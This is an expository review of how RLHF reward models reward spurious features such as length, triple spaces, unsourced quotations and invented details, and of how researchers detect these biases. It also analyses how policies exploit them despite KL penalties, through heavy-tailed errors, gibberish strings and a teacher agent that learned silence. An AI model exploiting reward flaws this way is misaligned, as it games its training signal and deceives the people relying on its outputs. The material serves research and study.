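Length predicted the labels only weakly. A reward model that detected only which answer was longer would give that feature a weight of 0.23 on WebGPT and 0.54 on RLCD, by the formula from the worked example. Yet the scores of eight answers to the same prompt correlated strongly with their lengths, most of all on WebGPT, where length predicted the labels least. The WebGPT reward model had probably learned little besides length, so even a small weight on length could determine most of the ranking.

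Singhal and colleagues also tracked how confidently the reward models ranked each training pair. The models gave the two answers in most pairs nearly equal scores. When they were confident, they usually scored the longer answer higher, and they did so in nearly all their confident mistakes. The researchers suspect that a small set of easy pairs had a disproportionate influence on training. Balancing the data by length nearly eliminated the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT and Stack but left it at 0.62 on RLCD, so an excess of longer preferred answers in the data can't be the whole explanation.

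To estimate the share of the reward gain not due to length, the group sorted answers by length into 20-token ranges and compared scores before and after PPO within each range. On WebGPT and Stack, the answers from before and after PPO barely overlapped in length, so those estimates are unreliable. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more, and the share not due to length was 15% on WebGPT and 57% on Stack.

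In another test, the group discarded the reward model and rewarded the policy only for approaching a target length. Simulated judges built from OpenAI models preferred the resulting policy's answers to the starting policy's 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. On the other two datasets, the length-only reward did slightly better than the learned one. By this measure, these reward models contributed little beyond length. The experiments are from 2023 and use small datasets, so they don't establish how strongly current reward models depend on length.

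### Web links and polite phrases

Some learned features are much more specific. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* applied sparse autoencoders to the internal layers of a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on HH-RLHF. It examined the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences, estimated which features mattered most, and removed those features one at a time to see how the score changed.

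Web addresses and "I don't know" lowered the score. As a reply to a question about the capital of France, "I don't know" scored below an insulting joke. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score, as did telling the user "You're right" and admitting to a mistake. Removing the relevant features usually closed only part of the gap in scores, so other parts of the network also contributed.

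The data for web addresses closely resemble the worked example. A commenter on the post counted the training pairs in which only one answer contained "https://". Labellers rejected that answer in 940 pairs and preferred it in 199. A reward model that could detect only web addresses would give them a weight of $\ln(199/940)$, or −1.55. One plausible cause is that chatbots of the time often invented links. Labellers would then have been right to reject many of these answers, but the model would deduct the same points for a useful link.

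The counts for "I don't know" were 230 and 165, which would give a weight of only −0.33. The phrase's very low score in the test must therefore have other causes. One is probably that the phrase fails to answer an easy question.

The post also describes some features that responded to topics such as famous people and film titles, but putting these in an answer didn't shift the score as expected. The post's author suspects that these features actually respond to items in a list. The test answers were all short. The reward model was also weak even by 2024 standards, so stronger reward models may have fewer such quirks.

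### Shortcuts in a benchmark

Test data can contain shortcuts too. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used a language model to propose simple patterns in RewardBench 2, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. It kept the patterns that were significantly associated with correct or incorrect answers and held up on a separate part of the data. It measured each association with an odds ratio, which divides the odds for answers with the pattern by the odds for answers without it.

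| Part of the benchmark | Pattern | Associated with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Incorrect answers | 6.4 |
| Safety | Apologetic language | Correct answers | 25.5 |
| Math | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Correct answers | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Markdown headings | Correct answers | 2.8 |
| Ties | Names of Harry Potter houses | Correct answers | 3.6 |

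In the sixth part, which tests precise instruction following, none of 95 candidate patterns survived.

Not all of these are shortcuts. In the safety part, refusing is often right, and refusals normally include apologies. The questions in the Ties part have several acceptable answers, so a question about the Hogwarts houses would produce the Harry Potter result without any flaw in the labels, though *UNMASK* attributes that result to noise in the annotation. The stock phrase in the mathematics part is harder to justify, because it doesn't affect whether a solution is correct.

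*UNMASK* presents the length effect as confirmation of the earlier findings on length, but in the Focus and Ties parts longer answers were more often incorrect. Favouring length would therefore lower a reward model's score on those parts, while favouring brevity would raise it even if the model were no better at recognising correct answers.

Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test any reward models, so their study shows which shortcuts are available but not which ones reward models use. A model may not use an available shortcut. Their main experiments used classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They removed patterns from the text and checked whether the prediction changed. One pattern with an odds ratio of 10 had no reliable effect on either of the two classifiers they tested. The method also can't find most topic confounds, because few topics can be identified by a simple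 test for particular words.

### Values inherited from the pretrained model

A reward model can also inherit wrong features from the language model it starts as. Preference training changes only what affects the loss on the preference pairs. If no pair bears on whether "freedom" should outscore "love", the loss is the same whichever way the network ranks them, and the original ranking may survive.

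In their 2026 follow-up, Christian and colleagues looked for such leftovers with two lists of words that psychologists use to study values. One covers agency, or individual achievement, with words such as "success" and "ability", and the other covers communion, or relationships with others, with words such as "family" and "friendship". They tested the same ten reward models as before. When the prompt asked for something good, the models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower, compared with those built on Gemma. In the Gemma models, an average of five of the top ten words were communion words and none were agency words. In the Llama models, the averages were 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

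The underlying language models already showed this difference in the probabilities they gave to these words, both before and after they were trained to follow instructions.

The group then trained reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma model, using identical data and settings. With 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. When the group varied the amount of data, about 100,000 pairs removed most of the gap. But reward models built on Qwen, which lean even further towards communion than Gemma, still differed from both the Llama and Gemma ones after 100,000 pairs.

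A large gap also remained between two publicly available reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had added a loss term that preserves the language model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its values. The number of pairs needed therefore depends on the training method and on whether the data contain relevant comparisons, since a million pairs about code might not change how a model ranks "love" and "freedom".

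The experiments with identical data are strong evidence that the starting model matters, because nothing else differed. Their practical importance is less certain, partly because the prompts again asked for very short answers. Preferring "freedom" to "love" is a concern only because the ranking came from pretraining, when the reward model is supposed to represent the labellers.

### When people do want the feature

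A feature is spurious if people wouldn't care about it with everything else held equal. Researchers can test this by rewriting answers to change the feature and little else. Length is a difficult case because longer answers usually contain more content, and people who don't want padding may still prefer a longer answer that explains more.

Singhal and colleagues accept that length may be legitimate to reward, and one of their comparisons supports this. On WebGPT, the longest of eight samples from the starting policy had 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons with ordinary samples. The policy trained on the length-only reward wrote shorter answers, averaging 118 tokens, but won 56%, so the judges can't have been responding to length alone. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the policy from using repetitive filler, so it had to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive.

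Treating length as purely spurious can introduce errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which two methods of weakening the link between length and reward more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favoured the longer answer. The right weight for length evidently depends on the prompt. For example, a comparison of three mortgages needs many more words than a date.

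That suggests looking for features that raise the score regardless of the prompt. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, training reward models to emphasise information that relates an answer to its prompt. It is a useful rule of thumb, but some legitimate features, such as correct grammar, improve almost any answer, and some spurious ones, such as flattery, can be tailored to the prompt. The method of Ng and colleagues has a different limitation. When someone names length as the spurious feature, the method treats every property that varies with length as spurious, which could include how informative an answer is.

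Some features reflect what labellers want but developers do not. On LMArena, a website where the public compares chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points. Movva and colleagues found that many of the refused requests were harmful, and that users had voted, knowingly or not, for the unsafe answer. A reward model trained on these votes picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety questions, where guessing would achieve 25%. Reversing the labels of 1,000 comparisons like these raised this to 46.2%. The original reward model had learned its labellers' preferences well enough, so the feature was not spurious.

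Labellers also disagree about what makes an answer better. In the Community Alignment dataset, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's win rate by 48 percentage points, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the labellers preferred paragraphs. A single score per answer can't satisfy both groups, and a policy optimised against it will give everyone bullet points.

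## How can one find out what a reward model wrongly rewards?

If someone suspects that a reward model overrates a feature, they can rewrite answers to add or remove the feature and compare the scores. Features that nobody suspects are harder to find. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used language models both to propose features and to test them. They applied the method to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two reward models that Zhang and colleagues attacked with gibberish. On some subjects, the model scored answers higher when they had three spaces between words instead of one.

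### Changing one feature at a time

The simplest test compares the average score of answers that have a feature with the average score of those that don't. This can mislead, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated the problem by adding typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. The comparison then showed a large penalty for beginning with a vowel, but the typos caused it.

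Rewriting the reviews to change only the first letter didn't solve the problem, because GPT-4o corrected typos even when told to change nothing else. One review that began with a vowel and had typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite began with a consonant, had no typos and scored −5.6, so starting with a vowel still seemed to lower the score by two points. Reber and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite that version to begin with a vowel again. The second rewrite also had no typos and scored −5.6.

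They therefore compare the two rewrites and ignore the original. For an answer that has the feature, let $y'$ be the rewrite without it and $y''$ the rewrite of $y'$ that restores it. The estimated effect is

$$\delta = r(x, y'') - r(x, y')$$

The rewriter's unwanted changes cancel out on average if they are the same in both directions and their effect on the score simply adds to the feature's effect. In the typo experiment, this estimate stayed near zero however many typos the group added, while the other two moved further from zero. The method is also cheap, since rewriting 25,000 reviews twice costs about $60.

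On several highly ranked reward models, double rewriting gave much smaller effects for length than the simple comparison did. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of simple comparisons, which is a good reason to distrust correlations between length and score. But this doesn't account for the older results of Singhal and colleagues, whose policies did write longer answers after training.

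### A definition that a program can check

Wang and colleagues measure each feature $A$ in two ways, using pairs of answers to the same prompt that differ only in that feature:

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{\text{with}}) - r(x, y_{\text{without}})\big], \qquad J(A) = \text{share of pairs in which the judge prefers } y_{\text{with}}$$

Ties count as half. The feature is a bias if $R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$, meaning it raises the reward but a judge model, here Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually prefers the answer without it. The second condition is necessary because a reward model should reward many features, such as a correct explanation.

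In most pairs, the version without the feature is the original answer, which avoids a second rewrite. The same design went wrong in the typo experiment. Wang and colleagues tried to limit this problem by telling the rewriting models not to correct mistakes or make other improvements, and by using three models from different companies for the final tests. A language model graded how well the rewrites avoided unnecessary changes, and gave about 95% or more of them at least 9 out of 10. A change that all three rewriters tend to make could still distort the results.

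### The search loop

The group wrote short descriptions of 20 topics, such as "how-to guides for everyday tasks", and had language models write user prompts for each. They searched each topic separately:

1. Six open language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model reads these and proposes features that are more common in high-scoring answers. After merging similar proposals, the search starts with about 64 candidates.
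2. GPT-5 mini adds each feature to a sample of answers, and the program measures $R(A)$ and $J(A)$.
3. The program drops the weakest candidates and keeps about 16, favouring those that no other candidate beats on both measures.
4. A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and the search returns to step 2.
5. After five rounds of measurement, up to ten candidates go on to validation with new prompts and all three rewriters.

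The group doesn't tell the proposing model that it is looking for reward model biases, because it might then list the well-known ones. They also reverse the scores it sees, so that the answers the reward model scores highest appear worst. This encourages the proposing model to look for faults in those answers.

To pass validation, a candidate must meet both halves of the definition with a p-value below 0.05 after Bonferroni correction. The correction multiplies each p-value by the number of candidates tested, because some candidates in a long list would otherwise pass by luck. The group then removed duplicates and features that people wouldn't mind, which left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics.

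They tested these 17 on prompts that the search had never used. Each candidate now had three p-values, one per rewriter, and the group doubled the middle one, so a low result required support from at least two rewriters. With a threshold of 0.01 after correction, 10 of the 17 passed for both the reward model and the judge. Half of those ten are in this table, with the range across the three rewriters:

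| Topic of the prompts | Feature added | Change in reward | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | Suggests a mental health professional if the topic is distressing | +2.46 to +3.20 | 17–26% |
| The model's consciousness | Explains technical terms in brackets | +1.47 to +2.16 | 26–39% |
| Made-up events | Quotes a named official without a source | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8–18% |
| Political opinions | Three spaces between words | +1.00 to +1.27 | 2% |
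| Unethical behaviour | Lists mistakes that get people caught | +0.12 to +1.87 | 21–57% |

The evidence for the last of these is weaker than for the others. In Claude Haiku's rewrites, the feature raised the reward, but the judge slightly preferred the answers that had it. In Grok's rewrites, the judge disliked the feature, but the reward hardly changed. Only GPT-5 mini's rewrites clearly met both halves of the definition. The feature passed because the group tested the two halves separately, and a different pair of rewriters supported each half. The same is true of one other confirmed bias, encouraging people who believe in a conspiracy theory to collect evidence.

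Some of the failures probably occurred because the search used only GPT-5 mini as its rewriter, and so selected features that this model happened to add in a high-scoring way. For TikTok ideas, long bullet points raised the reward in the final test by 6.37 points in GPT-5 mini's rewrites but by only 0.27 and 0.99 points in the other two models' rewrites.

Another difficulty is that many of the original answers were bare refusals. In one example, the original is "I can't help with that", and the rewrite adds a sentence recommending a mental health professional. The reward model may simply give higher scores to refusals that contain something else. Adding other harmless sentences of the same length would show how much of the effect is due to the advice.

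### Triple spaces and invented details

The search reached triple spaces by accident. A typo in one of the sampled answers led the proposing model to suggest spelling errors as a feature. Spelling errors lowered the reward by 0.40, and a variation, repeated words, lowered it by 0.76. Neither was a bias, but both survived selection. The next variation, extra spacing, raised the reward by 0.91, and triple spaces came after that. None of the sampled answers had triple spaces, so the search couldn't have found the feature by comparing those answers alone.

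On the test prompts, triple spaces added about 1.2 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that predicts that 77% of people would prefer the badly spaced version, but the judge preferred it 2% of the time.

The effect depends heavily on the subject. Wang and colleagues measured it on all 20 topics:

| Topic | Effect of triple spaces on reward |
|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | +2.37 |
| The model's consciousness | +2.31 |
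| Medical advice | +1.09 |
| How-to guides | +0.25 |
| Python debugging | −2.20 |
| Short scientific explanations | −2.34 |
| Workplace emails | −3.68 |

The average over the 20 topics is only +0.07, so a test on an even mix of topics would have found almost no effect. The effect was more common on conversational prompts that call for plain text, but scientific explanations don't fit this pattern, and the cause is unknown.

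The effect of lists on the reward also depends on the subject. Adding them raised the reward by 0.02 on 512 prompts from a broad mix of datasets and by 2.30 on 64 how-to questions. The larger increase may be reasonable, since numbered steps suit instructions. The comparison measured only the reward, so it doesn't establish that lists are a bias on how-to questions. But the results show that a reward model can strongly favor a feature on one subject even when its average effect across a broad mix of prompts is close to zero.

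The result about invented details matters more in practice. After the search found the unsourced quotations, Wang and colleagues wrote a broader feature by hand: specific, subtly false details about an event that never happened. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the answers that had them only 15.6% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that gap into a prediction that about 93% of people would choose the answer with the false details. The group speculates that rewards like this help explain why RLHF can make language models more convincing without making them more accurate, but they didn't train a policy to check.

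This case also shows why someone has to read the pairs at the end. The search produced a description of one symptom, the quotation from an official, but people had to recognise the more general flaw.

### What the search can miss

The group planted biases to find out how often the first step overlooks a real one. They took an ordinary reward model and added a fixed bonus to the score of any answer with a chosen feature. A second copy, which served as the judge, subtracted the same amount. They added random noise to both scores to represent everything else that affects them. The three planted features were an opening such as "Sure", section headings, and lists.

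The proposing model often named the right feature even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. It did best when many of the sampled answers had the feature and many didn't. Each setting had only ten trials, so the exact rates are uncertain. The success under heavy noise may also partly reflect guessing, because headings and lists are obvious things to mention when describing chatbot answers, and a model could propose them without learning anything from the scores. The test is therefore little evidence that the model would find unusual features such as triple spaces.

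The group also compared the loop with a flat search, which generates all its candidates at once and tests them without further rounds. Each version tested 320 candidates per topic. To score a run, they added up the strengths of the biases it found, with a discount for near-duplicates:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i R(A_i)\,\big(1 - \max_{j<i} \text{similarity}(A_i, A_j)\big)$$

The biases are ranked by strength, and each is compared with the stronger ones before it. Five rounds with four variations each did best, followed by three rounds with eight, and the flat search came last. This result fits the history of triple spaces, but it needs repeating because the group ran each version only once and only six topics produced any biases that passed validation.

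The study covers one family of reward models, because calls to the judge were expensive. Its prompts are synthetic, so the biases may be more or less common in real use. The 13 topics without a finding may still have biases.

The judge is a more basic limitation. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the reward model both overrate a feature, $J(A)$ will be above 0.5 and the search will discard it. Judge models strongly preferred model-written answers to human-written ones in *HREF*, so shared biases are likely. The judge may also penalize something that many people would welcome, such as bracketed explanations of technical terms. These possible errors hardly matter for triple spaces, because anyone can see that the spacing is wrong.

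*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses human preferences on pairs of rewritten answers instead of relying on a judge model. It reports how often a reward model favours the version with more of a feature, and how often that choice disagrees with the human majority. Human preferences are a better standard, but collecting them is too expensive for a search that tests hundreds of candidates. A sensible compromise would be to search with a judge model and have people check the final list.

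### Training a model to explain the scores

In *RewardExplainer* (September 2026), He, Wu and colleagues trained a language model to read two answers and describe what made the reward model score one of them higher. They first trained it to imitate GPT-4o's explanations of 4,825 pairs. The language model then wrote several explanations for each of 4,000 further pairs, and the group tested these by rewriting the answers. An explanation passed if adding the feature it described to the lower-scoring answer raised that answer's score, and removing the feature from the higher-scoring answer lowered its score. The group then trained the language model a second time to make the passing explanations more likely.

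The group did this separately for three reward models and tested the results on 300 new pairs for each model. The best explainer for each reward model passed both tests 41% to 48% of the time, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o, so training clearly helps. Any change in the right direction counts, however small, so edits that moved scores up or down at random would pass about 25% of the time.

He and colleagues then used the explainer to look for biases in a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B. From a sample of 50 pairs, they kept explanations that passed both tests on pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human label. These reduced to six features:

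- padding
- formal or technical wording
- repeating the user's own context
- extra applications that nobody asked for
- more definite wording
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty.

The human label here replaces the judge model, but it applies to the whole answer. Someone may have rejected an answer that stated its uncertainty because it also contained a factual error, so the disagreement doesn't show that people dislike the feature. By contrast, the judge in Wang and colleagues' study compared answers that differed in little besides the feature. Stating uncertainty is often good practice, and is a fault only when the numbers are invented.

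As a further check, the group added the six features to rejected answers and retrained the reward model on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones. Its score on JudgeBiasBench, which tests for known biases, rose from 69.0% to 74.5%. The same amount of ordinary preference data alone raised it to 70.1%, so most of the gain came from the targeted pairs. On RewardHackBench, which pairs good answers with flawed copies, the mix raised the score from 70.2% to 78.7%, but ordinary data alone achieved most of that gain, reaching 76.2%.

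### Why a high benchmark rank doesn't rule this out

The Skywork reward model with these preferences for triple spaces and invented details had the highest score on RewardBench 2, at 84.1%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones. The Skywork model did so on 84.6% of the questions about factual accuracy.

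These results are consistent because a benchmark of ordinary answers is unlikely to contain two that differ only in spacing. The factual questions mostly come from real conversations, whereas the preference for invented details appeared on questions about events that never happened.

One can test a reward model by slightly altering a benchmark's inputs in ways that shouldn't affect which answer is better. *reWordBench* (2025) did this with the first version of RewardBench, on which the best reward models exceed 95% accuracy. Accuracy fell substantially, in many cases to below chance.

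A reward model's average score can also hide specific failures. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduced RewardHackBench, which has 1,203 pairs of answers in 13 categories. For the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys prepared good answers, and GPT-5 mini rewrote each one to include a single flaw while keeping its length and structure. Eight open reward models picked the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of all test pairs, and the largest, with 20 billion parameters, did worse overall than two smaller ones. A model with 3 billion parameters averaged 74% and was right on every pair in one category, but it picked the good answer in only 21% of the pairs where the flawed answer left out necessary caveats. It had apparently learned to favour confident answers.

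Benchmarks can be better designed. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 16 test designs on mathematics problems, where a correct final answer serves as the gold reward. For each of 14 reward models, they ran best-of-n with up to 1,024 samples and fitted the best-of-n curve from Gao and colleagues to both rewards. With $f$ for the gold curve, $g$ for the proxy curve and $k$ for the largest distance from the base policy, they defined the degree of overoptimisation as

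$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(d) - g(d)|\,\mathrm{d}d}{\int_0^k f(d)\,\mathrm{d}d}$$

A $\gamma$ of zero means the proxy reward tracks the gold reward exactly. The original RewardBench design explained only 1% to 3% of the variation in $\gamma$. It paired human solutions with wrong answers from GPT-4. The human solutions were much shorter than typical machine-written ones, so a reward model could tell the two apart without checking the mathematics. A design that compared three correct answers with three incorrect ones, all from a variety of language models, explained 84% to 94%.

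However, the designs that best predicted $\gamma$ weren't the best at predicting the results of PPO. Malik and colleagues similarly found that scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 performance across 113 reward models but predicted PPO results poorly. Reward models scoring anywhere from about 50% to 68% produced similar policies, and some of the highest-scoring models produced worse ones because they came from a different base model than the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient.

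### Choosing a diagnostic

Each method changes something different, so a reward model can pass one test and fail another. Some flaws appear only when researchers compare several reward models or watch a training run. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), for example, traces one case of overoptimisation to a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly.

| Diagnostic | What it varies | What it can show | What it misses |
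|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | Which ordinary answers the reward model compares | How often it ranks them correctly | Answers unlike those in the test |
| Altered benchmark inputs | Wording or layout, with the same meaning | Scores that depend on form | Changes that nobody thought to include |
| Good answers paired with flawed copies | One chosen flaw | Which flaws the reward model overlooks | Flaws outside the chosen categories |
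| Average scores with and without a feature | Nothing, since it uses existing answers | Features worth testing | Whether the feature or something that goes with it affects the score |
| Single rewrite | One feature, plus the rewriter's side effects | Roughly how much the feature changes the score | Which part of the change comes from side effects |
| Double rewrite | One feature, with similar side effects in both versions | A cleaner estimate of the feature's effect | Features that a rewriter can't change separately |
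| Automated bias search | The list of features to test | Biases that nobody suspected | Biases that the judge shares, and rare features |
| Trained explainer | Which differences between two answers it names | Likely reasons for individual scores | Whether people object to those features |
| Search over tokens | The whole answer, readable or not | That worthless answers can score highly | Why they do, and whether ordinary training would reach them |
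| Random-token baseline | Tokens, without any search | Whether strangeness alone earns a high score | Rare high-scoring strings |
| Several reward models on the same answers | The reward model | Scores that depend on one model's quirks | Errors that all the models share |
| Monitoring a training run | The policy, as training changes it | Flaws that this policy exploits | Flaws that this run doesn't reach |

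## Does a penalty for straying from the base policy prevent the problem?

A search may reach flaws in the reward model that developers have not found and so cannot yet fix. The KL penalty offers some protection against these flaws because it penalises the policy for moving away from the base policy, whatever the reason. It works best against text that the base policy would almost never write. It is less reliable against bad answers in ordinary language and against strange behaviour simple enough for a language model to predict.

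### Why gibberish should be expensive

Suppose the base policy writes a certain string with probability $q$, and the optimised policy always writes it. The KL divergence is then $\log(1/q)$. If the base policy assigns equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 32,000, each token adds 10.4 nats to the divergence, so a string of 100 random-looking tokens adds about 1,000 nats. With a penalty of strength $\beta = 0.1$, the string must outscore ordinary answers by more than 100 points for writing it to increase the penalised reward.

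Zhang, Huo and colleagues turned off the penalty in their search for gibberish. Their highest-scoring strings scored an average of 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers. At 10 nats per token, an ordinary policy would incur a penalty of about 20,000 nats for a string of 2,048 tokens, or 2,000 points at $\beta = 0.1$. On this estimate, even a much weaker penalty would outweigh the strings' higher scores.

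A policy could instead use the string occasionally and otherwise behave like the base policy. If it writes the string with probability $\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is small but much larger than $q$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \alpha \log\frac{\alpha}{q}, \qquad \text{gain in proxy reward} = \alpha\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the string's lead over the average answer. Halving $\alpha$ halves the gain and roughly halves the cost, so each point still costs about $\log(1/q)/\Delta$ nats. Rare use becomes cheap only if the policy can move on to ever higher-scoring answers whose scores grow faster than $\log(1/q)$. Whether such answers exist depends on the tail of the reward distribution.

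### Unlimited reward at almost no cost

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the answer's true value and $X$ is the reward model's error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} e^{st}\,P(X > t) = \infty \quad \text{for every } s > 0$$

Other distributions are light-tailed, including the normal and the exponential. Financial returns are a familiar example of heavy tails.

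If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policy achieves any average reward one cares to name, with a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. To construct it, pick a high threshold $t$ and raise the share of answers that score above $t$ to $c/t$, leaving the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged. These answers contribute more than $(c/t) \times t = c$ points to the average. The table shows the cost for $c = 10$ when the base policy's scores have three different tails:

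| Threshold $t$ | New share of answers above $t$ | KL, tail of $1/t^3$ (heavy) | KL, tail of $e^{-t}$ (light) | KL, normal tail (light) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 | 50,000 |

The average proxy reward rises by about 10 points or more in every case. With the heavy tail, an answer that scores ten times as high is only a thousand times rarer, which adds 6.9 nats to the penalty for each use. The policy uses that answer a tenth as often, so the total penalty falls. With the exponential tail, the penalty per use rises in proportion to the score, and the total stays near 10 nats. With the normal tail, the penalty per use rises faster than the score, so the total rises.

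The true value gains almost nothing from this if $V$ is light-tailed, because a small divergence can hardly change its average. For a normally distributed $V$, 0.02 nats allow a shift of at most 0.2 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this result, in which the proxy reward grows without limit while the true value stays at the base policy's level. A stronger penalty doesn't help, because for any $\beta$ the reward minus the penalty still has no upper limit. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved a related result without assuming a KL penalty. They found that the tail of the gap between goal and measure determines whether too much optimisation is merely useless or harmful.

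These policies exist mathematically, but training still has to find them. In the last row of the table, the base policy produces an answer above the threshold once in $10^{12}$ attempts. A reader of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post presenting the same theory, objected that such huge rewards would stand out as outliers during training. The post had called it "impossible" to recognise such a policy from its actions. Its author changed this to "difficult" but remained worried about future training methods in which people can't inspect the rewards so easily.

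### Why independent, light-tailed errors do less harm

The factor $e^{U/\beta}$, by which the ideal policy under a KL penalty reweights each answer, splits in two:

$$e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta} \cdot e^{X/\beta}$$

If the error is independent of the value, the second factor raises the probability of good and bad answers equally on average, so the true value rises exactly as much as it would if the reward were $V$ alone. Selecting for the error increases the divergence from the base policy but does no other harm.

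This argument requires the average of $e^{X/\beta}$ to be finite. The average is always finite when the error is normal, finite only for large enough $\beta$ when the error is exponential, and never finite when the error is heavy-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues prove similar results for a policy that picks at random among answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If value and error are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, a proxy reward of 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to consist of 5 points of each as of 10 points of error and none of value. If the error instead exceeds any large $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, it exceeds 100 with a probability of one in a million. With 10 points of value, an error of 90 would be enough to reach a proxy reward of 100. An error above 90 is only 37% more likely than one above 100, but a value of at least 10 has a probability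 of about one in $10^{23}$. Almost every answer with such a high proxy reward would therefore have an ordinary value and a very large error.

The group checked this by simulating best-of-n with up to 65,536 samples. With normally distributed errors, the true value kept rising. With most of the heavy-tailed distributions, it rose at first, then began to fall at around 100 or 1,000 samples. With the heaviest tail they tried, it never rose noticeably.

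They also trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on a deliberately corrupted reward. A reward model supplied the "true" value, and the group added a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. The software adjusted the KL penalty to aim for a divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later, the answers were almost entirely "the", and the proxy reward passed a billion. This shows that PPO can find such a flaw despite an adaptive penalty, but "the" is the most common word in English, so PPO didn't have to find anything rare. The group notes that limiting the size of the rewards would have prevented the failure.

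### Tails of two real reward models

To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B and a smaller model built on Pythia 1.4B to each score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The Pythia model's scores looked normally distributed. Starling's had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but the plots weren't enough to tell whether it was heavy in the strict sense.

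A real base policy doesn't write random tokens, so the group also had Llama 2 7B-chat write 16,000 answers of up to 133 tokens, each starting from five random tokens. Starling's scores for these were approximately normal, with no sign of a heavy upper tail. But a sample of this size can't show how answers much rarer than one in 16,000 would score. The test also measures the tail of the proxy reward, not of the error. A light-tailed proxy reward still makes heavy-tailed errors unlikely, because large errors would have to cancel against large values of the opposite sign.

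To look further into the tail, they searched for high-scoring strings with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a faster relative of the GCG algorithm. After 1,000 iterations, the best 133-token string scored 2.2377. Its log-probability under Llama was −1,339.70, or about 10 nats per token. If a policy wrote this string 1% of the time and otherwise matched Llama, the cost and gain would be

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx 0.01 \times (\ln 0.01 + 1339.70) = 13.35 \text{ nats}$$

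$$\text{gain} = 0.01 \times (2.2377 + 0.3329) = 0.0257$$

The paper prints both results, but each of its formulas has a minus sign where the formulas here have a plus. The printed gain follows only if Llama's average reward is −0.3329. If the average is +0.3329, the gain is 0.019. Either gain is tiny for a divergence of 13.35 nats from the base policy. Best-of-n reaches that divergence at about 1.7 million samples, and with normally distributed rewards, the best of that many lies about five standard deviations above the average.

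This search on this model found nothing worth exploiting under a KL penalty. However, both reward models are old and fairly small, and the search was short. Zhang, Huo and colleagues later found gibberish that scored far higher on a newer reward model, but those strings are also much longer, so their scores alone don't overturn the conclusion. If the strings add 10 nats of KL per token, their 26-point lead over GPT-5 would require almost 800 nats per point, compared with about 520 for the Starling string. The comparison depends on whether they really add 10 nats per token.

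### Strange behaviour that is easy to predict

A language model gives a low probability to the start of an odd pattern, but once the pattern is established, it may give a high probability to more of the same. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, showed how a policy can exploit this. They trained an agent to play a teacher talking to a student. Both the student and the base policy were Mixtral, an open language model. The agent's reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent had a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for straying from the base policy over a 256-token conversation, instead of a penalty.

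When allowed 20 nats of divergence from the base policy, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5. The first few silences used most of the allowed divergence. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. When allowed 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5 chose the base policy's conversations over the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons, and over the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

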